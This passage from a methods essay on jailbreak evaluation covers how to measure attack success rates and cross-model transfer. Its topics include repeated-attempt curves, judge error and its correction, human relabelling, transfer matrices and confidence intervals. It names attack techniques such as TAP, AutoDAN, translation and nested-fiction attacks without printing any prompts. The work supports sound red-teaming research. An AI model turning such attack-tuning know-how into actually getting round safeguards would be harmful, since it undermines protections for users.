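Experimenters can also record how many tries each request takes to first succeed, much as medical researchers record the time until a patient relapses. The *survival function* $S(K)$ is the share of requests that have not succeeded after $K$ tries, so $\text{ASR}(K) = 1 - S(K)$. The *hazard* is the chance that a request that has not yet succeeded will succeed on the next try. If a test ends before a request succeeds, the request's count is *censored*, meaning that the experimenter knows only that success would have taken more tries. Survival methods can use censored records, which is especially helpful when some requests got more tries than others.

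In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful requests to three small models, up to ten times each with identical wording. After ten tries, 48% of the requests had still not succeeded on Phi-3 Mini, compared with 90% on Llama 3.2 3B and 93% on Qwen3 4B. The difference between Llama and Qwen could easily be due to chance.

The paper reports that the median time to jailbreak Phi-3 Mini was two tries. But 57% of requests had still not succeeded after five tries, so the median over all requests must be more than five. The published median apparently covers only the requests that succeeded, which makes a model look quicker to jailbreak than it is.

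On Phi-3 Mini the hazard fell over time, and Topol suggests that the safeguards weaken during a critical window in the first six tries. Differences in difficulty between requests would produce the same pattern without any change in the model. Suppose 30 of 100 requests each have a 50% chance of success per try and the other 70 have a 1% chance. The hazard is about 16% on the first try. By the sixth, nearly all the easy requests have succeeded and dropped out, and the hazard is below 2%.

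This also affects how to read results for newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested TAP, which, like PAIR, revises its prompts using the target's answers. TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. The study concludes that deeper search brings diminishing returns, which is fair for the attack as a whole. But the later steps mostly faced requests on which earlier attempts had failed, so these counts don't show whether revising the prompt helped on a given request.

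*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents attacked in several languages, handles this better by counting how many attack strategies an agent resists before one works. It then estimates how much the language raises or lowers the hazard, which is the chance that the next strategy works given that the earlier ones failed. Each harmful goal has its own baseline hazard, so differences in difficulty between goals don't distort the comparison between languages.

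### Reporting a curve

No single number of attempts, $K$, suits every purpose. Making many attempts reveals rare failures, but it also narrows the gap between strong and weak attacks as both approach the maximum success rate. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, one attack on an undefended Llama model succeeded on 49.9% of single tries, while random changes to the request succeeded on 11.3%. At 100 tries, the rates were 95% and 89%. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) recommends about three answers per prompt because further answers added little, but it tested small models and stopped at five answers. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, some attacks needed between 223 and 484 tries per request to reach a 95% success rate.

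The solution is to report the success rate as a curve over the number of attempts, $K$, with a second curve for plain requests repeated the same number of times at the same temperature. For example, a transferred attack might work on model B 10% of the time, while the plain request works 4% of the time.

| Tries per novel | Transferred attack | Plain question | Net transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
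| 1 | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 32 |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 2 |

The same attack's net transfer could be 2, 6 or 32 points, depending on the row. The two curves also show that reaching a 50% success rate takes about 7 tries with the attack and 17 without it.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest randomly changing the request as a tougher baseline, and the ADV-LLM result shows why a transfer study should include this baseline.

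An experimenter can estimate the whole curve from one set of tries. If $c$ of $n$ tries on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $K$ of them includes at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}, \qquad K \le n.$$

Averaging this over the requests gives $\text{ASR}(K)$. With one success in 100 tries and $K = 50$, the result is 50%, because half of all selections of 50 include the successful try. Putting the observed 1% into $1-(1-p)^K$ would give 39%. The selection formula treats all tries as interchangeable. If the attacker sends different prompts in a fixed order, such as starting with those that did best on the source, the curve should follow that order.

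All this requires a record of each attempt, including its wording, settings and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

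## Judging success when target models answer differently

A transfer study usually scores all its target models with the same judge. But models refuse, hedge and misunderstand in different ways, so the judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. This difference in judge error can look like a difference in how well the attacks transfer.

### How judges reach a verdict

The simplest judge is the keyword rule, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but if a target model refuses in words that aren't on the list, the refusal is scored as a successful jailbreak.

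HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests, comes with a classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained on labelled examples to decide whether an answer shows a particular harmful behaviour. Such a classifier may do badly on answers that differ from its training examples, such as the garbled text that some attacks produce.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. With the instructions from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, the judge gives a single overall verdict. With those from JailbreakRadar, an answer counts as a success only if it adds something to the prompt, gives or offers some of the requested information, and stays on the topic of the original request.

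A rubric splits the verdict into separate ratings. In StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, a language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$). It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of 0, and an answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness a score of 0.625. Researchers often count scores above 0.5 as successes. StrongREJECT also exists as a trained classifier that produces the score directly. The judge can rate specificity and convincingness without knowing the right answer, so a wrong answer could score as well as a correct one. A newer judge, JADES, divides the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

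### The same attack at 96.0% and 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues compared three kinds of judge on the answers that Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B gave to 50 harmful requests. They used a keyword rule, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and the StrongREJECT rubric with Qwen3 30B as the judge. The table gives success rates for three of their eight attacks, averaged over the models, and for plain requests, which they sent 100 times each to Llama 2.

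| | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain requests, best of 100 answers | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 final Vicuna answers for this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers don't help with the request, but they contain no refusal phrase.

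The classifier counted far more successes than the rubric for translated requests but none for the science-fiction attack, so the judges differ in more than strictness. The procedures also handled several answers to one request differently. The keyword rule counted a success if any answer lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier scored an answer chosen by a separate model, and the rubric judge took the highest score. The gaps in the table therefore reflect the whole scoring procedure.

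The rubric's low rates may not be accurate. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked this judge against human labels, and the Qwen3 model used as the judge had also helped build some of the attacks, including the persuasion attack. But for the repeated plain requests, an informal reading of the answers gave a success rate of about 42%, close to the rubric's 50%. Some answers that the other judges accepted were incoherent text containing words from the request.

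The choice of judge can also change a comparison between targets. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request scored 98% on Vicuna and 100% on Qwen3 under the keyword rule. Under the rubric, it scored 64% on Vicuna and 4% on Qwen3.

### How judge errors change the rate

The calculation of net transfer described a judge by two shares, $t$ and $f$. Researchers usually call them the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With these names, and with $\alpha$ as the true success rate, on average

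$$\text{observed ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

"True" means according to the written criterion for success, as careful human labellers would apply it.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still make one look safer. In their example, both targets have a true success rate of 50%, and 80% of the judge's verdicts are correct on each. Call the targets B and C:

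| | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Observed ASR | 46% | 60% |

On balance, the judge undercounts successes on B and overcounts them on C. If a paper reported only the judge's 80% accuracy, readers could not tell that the 14-point gap is an error.

Judges have sometimes made different errors on different targets. One research group found that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. The same group measured an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Language models used as judges may also favour their own outputs, which would skew the comparison if the judge is also one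 of the targets.

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), people rechecked a tenth of the judge's verdicts for each target model. Their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, fell sharply as the target's attack success rate rose (correlation −0.96). The most vulnerable models were small ones that gave many unclear replies. The smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, gave incoherent replies 31.1% of the time. Each agreement score is based on only about 80 replies, so small differences mean little. The judge's own confidence was only weakly related to agreement, so it could not replace the human check.

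Errors also matter more at some success rates than at others. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates rates below a certain threshold and understates rates above it. In the notation used here, the threshold is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})}.$$

A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% overstates an attack's success rate when the true rate is below 33%, and understates it when the true rate is above 33%. If an attack works on 80% of requests to the source model and 2% of requests to the target, the measured rates will be about 73% and 6.7%. The source rate is slightly too low, while the transfer rate is more than three times too high. False positives distort low success rates the most, and transferred attacks often have low success rates.

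### Why using the same judge isn't enough

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used a panel of five language models from different companies and counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. It argues that, because the panel is the same for every target, any bias in the panel moves all the rates in the same direction without changing the gaps between targets.

Judge errors don't add the same number of points to every target's rate, so subtracting one rate from another doesn't remove them. As with net transfer, if the TPR and FPR are the same for both targets, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which shrinks the gap but keeps the targets in the right order. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports a judge that misses 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a true gap of 20 points would appear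 as about 9. If the TPR or FPR differs between targets, even the order can be wrong. The benchmark's documentation describes its judge as stable enough to grade systems relative to each other, but also warns that the errors may vary between systems and may not cancel.

The red-team study checked that its ranking of targets stayed the same however many of the five judges had to agree that an attack succeeded. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one odd judge, but the check wouldn't reveal a mistake that all five share. The panel also reviewed only attempts that an earlier judge had marked as candidate successes, so it couldn't recover any successes that judge had missed.

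### Recovering the true rate

With known error rates, the formula can be solved for the true success rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For target B this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50, and for target C it gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

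The correction becomes unstable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because the judge then flags successes only slightly more often than failures. An error of one point in the observed ASR changes the corrected rate by 1.7 points if TPR − FPR is 0.60, and by 10 points if it is 0.10. If the TPR equals the FPR, the denominator is zero and the correction can't recover the true rate.

Since the error rates are themselves estimates, they add further uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

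$$\frac{\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \alpha^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the judge scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes used to estimate the FPR and TPR. With 200 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval for target B runs from about 35% to 65%. If the TPR were 55% and the FPR 45%, the same amount of data would give an interval from 0% to 100%.

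A negative result is another warning sign. If the judge flags 12% of a target's answers and its estimated FPR is 16%, the formula gives about −7%. This may be chance, or the FPR may have been measured on answers unlike this target's.

Measuring the error rates on one target and using them for all saves labelling work, but it can make the results less accurate. In the example, applying B's error rates to C would give C a corrected rate of 73% instead of 50%, leaving it further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%.

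*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points, because the judge's TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers.

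Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model and checking whether it differs between them, but notes that a small difference doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. In the example of B and C, TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both targets, yet sharing the error rates gives a badly wrong answer. Researchers should therefore compare TPR and FPR separately across models.

### Why one study finds 92% accuracy and another a coin flip

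In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Yujie Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. Three people labelled each answer, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks and leaves out refusals. People had labelled 73 of the 330 as successes. To compare the judging methods fairly, Mu ran five of them on the same language model. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is a separate model.

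JADES did best on JailbreakQR, with an accuracy of 92.3% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT came second with an accuracy of 89.5%, and HarmBench's classifier third with 88.3%. The researchers who built JADES also created JailbreakQR, so the set may reflect their idea of what counts as success. But JADES also did best, with an accuracy of 95.2%, on JailMeter-Eva, which the makers of a rival judge created.

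A judge can easily reach high accuracy when successful attacks are rare. On JailMeter-Eva, a judge that labeled every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5% accuracy, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged as successes were real successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported much worse results for judges. Compared against 6,642 human labels, four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, performed close to chance. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The judges' accuracy also varied with the combination of target and attack. On answers to requests sent without a jailbreak, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 27B.

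Most of this conflict probably comes from how the researchers chose the answers. To save labelling effort, they had people label only answers that StrongREJECT's trained classifier had flagged as harmful. This removed the ordinary refusals, which most judges get right, and the classifier had misjudged every harmless answer that remained. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) For the accuracy test, the researchers then balanced the sample to 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%.

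An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 answers consist of 100 real successes, 800 plain refusals and 100 confusing failures. Judge A flags only the successes and the confusing failures, and it flags all of them. Judge B flags 60 of the successes, 50 of the confusing failures and none of the refusals. Judge B is right on 91% of all 1,000 answers, but on only 55% of the 200 that Judge A flagged.

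The selection may not explain everything. JailMeter-Eva also leaves out refusals, and JADES still did well on it, although not all of the failures in JailMeter-Eva had first fooled another judge. The studies also used different target models and attacks, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't test JADES. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* accepted attempts to comply even if the content was wrong, while some of the judges it tested look for useful content.

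The studies suggest that judges separate refusals from other answers fairly well but are much less reliable on difficult cases. If a target refuses nearly every attack, a judge can be very accurate overall even if most of the successes it reports are false. Adding judges may not help much, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that the other three judges all got wrong.

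Neither study gives the error rates needed to correct a transfer rate for a particular target. Mu doesn't break the errors down by target model. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only answers that StrongREJECT flagged, so they can't show how many successes it missed.

### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are real successes. This removes the false positives but doesn't add back the missed successes. For single answers,

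$$\text{observed ASR}\times\text{precision} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha,$$

which is lower than $\alpha$ unless the judge catches every success. On target B, the judge's precision is 83%, so this correction turns 46% into 38%. On target C, the precision is 75%, and 60% becomes 45%. The full inversion gives the true 50% for both.

When people have labelled only flagged answers, multiplying by precision still gives a lower limit on the true rate. But researchers can't reuse one target's precision for another, even if the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both, because precision also depends on how common successes are. With B's error rates, precision would fall from 83% to 35% if the true success rate were 10% instead of 50%.

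### False positives over many attempts

When an attack counts as successful if any of many tries succeeds, a single false positive can make a failed attack look successful. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed answers as successes, independently each time, the repeated-attempt formula gives a 39.5% chance of at least one false success in 50 failed tries. Nguyen and colleagues use this calculation to argue that researchers should validate a judge on the whole procedure, including how it selects among several answers, and not only on single answers.

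Repeated answers to one request often resemble each other, so a judge's errors on them may not be independent. Biroli found that false positives were concentrated on particular requests. On the 20 hardest of 400 requests, a judge called Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers as successes, and almost all of its flags were false positives. If those errors were independent, a request with no real success would have a 76% chance of at least one flag in 100 answers.

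Biroli also rescored the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5 3B with HarmBench's classifier, which flagged 0.3% of them, compared with Granite's 4.4%. But each request had 30,000 answers, so even the stricter judge flagged at least one answer for 398 of the 400 requests. With this many tries, the share of requests with at least one flag is a poor measure of how often the model gives harmful answers.

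Attacks that make many tries gain the most from such errors. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer had an independent 22% chance of being a real success, ten of them would have a 92% chance of including at least one. Biroli's results suggest caution, since all ten flags on a very hard request could be false. It is safer to have a person read the flagged answers until one proves to be a real success.

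False positives can also build up when a judge's scores guide the search for an attack, because the search may find inputs that produce answers the judge wrongly flags. Using a different judge for the final scoring reduces this risk, but it can't remove mistakes that both judges share.

### Labelling a sample from each target

The remedy is to have people label a sample of each target's answers. For a study that scores single answers, the procedure could be:

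1. Write down the criterion for success. Give labellers the plain request and the answer, but hide the name of the target, the attack and the judge's verdict.
2. Divide each target's answers into those the judge flagged and those it didn't, and draw a random sample from each group. Include every attack in the comparison, since errors can vary by attack as well.
3. Have at least two people label each sampled answer, and settle their disagreements without looking at the judge's verdict.
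4. Weight the results by the size of each group before calculating the error rates.
5. Report the TPR and FPR for each target, with the number of labels and an interval for each rate.

The weighting is easy to overlook. Suppose model B gives 1,000 answers about the endings of detective novels, and the judge flags 200 of them as successes. People label 100 of the flagged answers and find 70 real successes, then label 100 of the 800 unflagged answers and find 5.

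| | Labelled | Real successes in sample | Answers in group | Estimated real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 70 | 200 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 5 | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 75 | 1,000 | 180 |

The estimated true success rate is 18%, compared with an observed 20%. The judge caught 140 of an estimated 180 successes, a TPR of 78%, and wrongly flagged 60 of an estimated 820 failures, an FPR of 7%. Calculating these rates from the 200 labels without weights would give a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 24%. Multiplying the observed rate by precision would give a success rate of 14%, because it leaves out the 40 successes the judge missed.

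For these 1,000 answers, the weighted count gives the true rate without the inversion formula. The formula becomes useful if the same target later gives a new batch of similar answers and the researchers want to reuse the error rates. If TPR − FPR is small, the formula is less useful, and it is better to rely on the weighted human labels alone.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) follows much of this procedure. People labelled 600 answers from four models. The researchers drew 400 answers from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with substantial attack success in early tests, balanced between those the automatic judge had flagged and those it had not. The judge missed 24.7% of real jailbreaks on Gemini and 23.0% on Grok. Its false positive rate was 4.6% on Gemini and below 3.0% on every other model.

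These errors differed little between the two targets but a lot by subject. The judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If attacks transferred to one target mainly in biology and to another mainly in cybersecurity, the judge would understate the first target's rate more, even if its error rates within each subject were the same for both targets. The sample was balanced by verdict, so the error rates also need weighting before they describe all the answers.

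The researchers then relabelled every answer on which the judge and the human label disagreed, without showing the labellers the earlier verdicts. This can correct human mistakes, but it also tends to overstate the judge's accuracy, because nobody rechecks the answers that the judge and the person both got wrong. Also relabelling a random sample of the agreements would reduce this bias.

Measuring transfer to robust targets takes more labels from the unflagged group. If people check 100 unflagged answers and find no successes, the share of missed successes in that group could still be as high as 3%. If the target's observed transfer rate is 2%, the true rate could then be more than twice that. Checking about 300 unflagged answers without finding a success would lower the upper limit on the missed share to 1%.

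The source model needs the same check if the study reports a conditional transfer rate. A false positive on the source adds a failed attack to the denominator, and a missed success leaves out an attack that worked.

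## Comparing many source and target models

A study with several source and target models usually presents its results as a *transfer matrix*. Each row is a source model, each column is a target model, and each cell gives the success rate of the row's attacks on the column's model. If the reader of detective novels builds 50 framed questions against each of three chatbots and tries every set on all three, the results fill a matrix with three rows and three columns.

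| Built against | Tried on A | Tried on B | Tried on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| C | 70% | 66% | 40% |

The diagonal gives the success rate of a direct attack on each source model, so average transfer rates should leave it out. Without it, the row averages show how useful each model is as a source (68% for C, 20% for B), and the column averages show how exposed each model is as a target (58% for B, 15% for C).

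If the cells contain conditional rates, the diagonal is 100% by definition unless the researchers rerun the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models from their contest and on two others. For each Claude and GPT model, at least half of the attacks that had already worked on it worked again, but the rates were well below 100%. A transfer rate of 44% in such a matrix is therefore a smaller drop from the source model's own rate than the 100% diagonal suggests.

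### What an average hides

In the JailbreakRadar transfer test by Chu and colleagues, all the attacks came from one source model, Vicuna, so each attack method has one row. The table shows the rows for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from existing jailbreaks, and TAP, which revises prompts using a model's answers.

| Target | AutoDAN | TAP | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | 87% | 56% | 38% |
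| PaLM 2 | 82% | 73% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 73% | 44% |
| Llama 2 | 39% | 34% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 63% | 38% |
| Llama 3 | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 | 29% | 30% | 39% |
| Average | 51% | 52% | 39% |

AutoDAN's average of 51% isn't close to its rate on any of the seven targets. It worked on 98% of requests on Vicuna itself and transferred very well to two models, but on three others it did worse than the plain requests. TAP has almost the same average, yet its rate on GPT-4 is nearly twice as high. Anyone interested in a particular target therefore needs the rate for that target rather than the average.

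An average also depends on how much weight each source gets. Dziemian and colleagues calculated each target's overall transfer rate from all 2,679 attacks, including those that came from the target itself. Only 44 of the attacks (1.6%) came from Claude Opus 4.5, which would count for 7.7% if all 13 sources had equal weight. The researchers warn that attacks from less robust models dominate the set.

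### Why A to B can differ from B to A

Su and colleagues built altered images against each of 18 image classifiers and tried them on the other 17, which gives 306 ordered source-target pairs. They report an unconditional transfer rate for each pair. Images built against VGG 16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but images built against Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG.

Those two cells alone could mean that VGG 16 is a good source or that Inception-v2 is an easy target. The full matrix helps to separate these explanations. Attacks made on the two VGG networks transferred much better than attacks from other sources across the whole range of targets, which appears as bright rows. An easy target would instead produce a bright column. Su and colleagues suggest that attacks from VGG networks transfer well because these networks consist of simple layers that all the other designs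 build on.

Some asymmetry can come from the test. The classifiers take images of different sizes, and resizing an altered image can spoil the attack, so the researchers cropped images when testing them on a network with a smaller input and added a white border when testing them on one with a larger input. Cropping and adding a border may not weaken the attack equally, so a difference between the two directions doesn't have to come from the networks.

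Researchers also have to report how they obtained the attacks in the matrix. If every model faces the same fixed list, a target's unconditional rate is the same for every source, so all the rows are identical. Conditional rates differ by row, but only because different attacks work on each source. In the web-agent test by Korgul and colleagues, for example, attacks that had worked on GPT-5 transferred at 82.5% on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. In the contest, people wrote attacks for particular models but could adapt what had worked on one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues note that this may have inflated transfer.

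### Does strength on the source predict success on the target?

In June 2025, Angell and colleagues directly measured whether testing attacks on the source helps to pick those that will work on the target, which a transfer rate doesn't show. In their study, also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, they tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 attack prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times.

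An attack's strength on the source is the average of the judge's ten scores, from 0 to 1. It succeeds on the target if the best of ten answers scores at least 0.5. To relate the two, the researchers used the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUROC. Draw one attack at random from those that succeeded on the target and one from those that failed, and let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be their strengths on the source. Then

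$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_+ > S_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_+ = S_-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every attack that transferred was stronger on the source model than every attack that failed to transfer, and 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts transfer no better than chance. Suppose five attacks have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on model A, and only the ones at 0.9 and 0.6 work on model B. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs, and the success is stronger on A in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. The transfer rate is 40%, because two of the five attacks work on B.

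The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. On AdvBench, with Qwen as the source and GPT-4.1-mini as the target, the AUROC calculated from the counts is about 0.73 for CoA and 0.48 for Jigsaw Puzzle, if success on the source is treated as a strength of 1 and failure as 0. But CoA worked on only 13% of requests on the target, while Jigsaw Puzzle worked on 59%.

Angell and colleagues compared each pair's AUROC with the similarity of the two models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes from a prompt before answering. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly to each one, and calculated how much the two models' lists overlap. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion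 parameters.

Models from one family may have similar representations but may also share training data, so this correlation doesn't show which matters. To test the effect of similarity, the researchers trained three source models to imitate the harmless answers of targets from other families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and attacks that were strong on the source worked better on the target after this training in all three. This is better evidence that similarity helps attacks transfer, although imitation may also have changed the source models in other ways.

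The researchers averaged the AUROC over both directions of each model pair, so the study's 380 ordered pairs give only 190 distinct values and can't show any asymmetry. A high AUROC may partly reflect requests that are easy on every model, or strategies that rarely work on any.

The study included no closed models as sources or targets, so it can't show whether the link between similarity and transfer holds for them. Computing the AUROC for a closed target requires only its answers, but measuring similarity requires internal representations that providers don't release. A closed service may also have filters that block a prompt before it reaches the model.

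Katzir and Elovici argue from experiments on image classifiers that predicting whether a particular attack will transfer is practically impossible. They built matching attacks against two source networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and tried both sets on 100 targets. The results agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because many attacks fooled no target. Without those attacks, agreement was 27%. A predictor could still have a high AUROC, which measures how well it ranks many attacks, while often being wrong about single ones. Their attacks are also unusually fragile because they stop at the source's decision boundary. Still, their result means that a row in a matrix describes one trained network, and retraining the same design could change the row.

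### Confidence intervals for one cell

If an experiment were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. The usual formula for these intervals relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use simulated data to show that the formula makes intervals too narrow when tests are small. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

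If an attack succeeds on none of 50 requests, the formula even gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to 7%. With $\hat p$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of requests and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

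| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| 200 of 500 | 40% | 36% to 44% |
| 20 of 500 | 4% | 2.6% to 6.1% |

Ten times as many requests make the interval about a third as wide. Many jailbreak studies use a number of requests closer to that in the first row. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 per target, and they don't claim that the differences between their rates are statistically significant.

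### Many answers to the same request

The second row applies only if the 500 results are independent. If a researcher sends 50 requests ten times each, an easy request will mostly succeed and a hard one will mostly fail. The tenth answer to a request therefore adds much less information than an answer to a new request.

Let $n$ be the number of requests, $m$ the number of answers to each, and $\rho$ the correlation between two answers to the same request. The results are then worth about

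$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho = 1/3$, the 500 answers are worth 125, and the interval for a 40% rate runs from 32% to 49% instead of 36% to 44%. If every request either always succeeds or always fails, they are worth 50.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters of related results. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, these were three times as large as the usual standard errors. Miller also shows that repeating requests has a limited benefit. If the requests' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, collecting two answers per request instead of one reduces the variance of the estimated rate by a third. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds in total, because the remaining third comes from the choice of requests.

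Different attacks on one request also form a cluster. Katzir and Elovici altered each of 1,000 images of digits in 100 ways. The share of targets that an image fooled had a standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same original, compared with 0.18 across all the images. The 100,000 attacks therefore provide little more information than 1,000 independent ones.

In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is about as wide as it would be for 90,000 independent attempts. But the attempts came from at most 464 people working on at most 18 scenarios, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. The success rate for new scenarios or new attackers must therefore be much more uncertain than the interval suggests.

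One remedy is to resample whole requests. The researcher draws 50 requests at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each one drawn, and recalculates the rate. The spread of the rates over thousands of draws gives the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for reworded versions of the same question. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the intervals should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

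Resampling can still understate the uncertainty when a test is small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both ordinary resampling and Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow with up to 100 questions. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate did well at every size. Resampling whole requests is reasonable with a few hundred requests, but with 50, using such a model or collecting more requests is better.

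### Comparing two targets on the same requests

Two targets usually face the same requests, and a comparison should use this. Suppose the reader sends the same 100 attacks to B and C:

| | Works on C | Fails on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on B | 30 | 15 | 45 |
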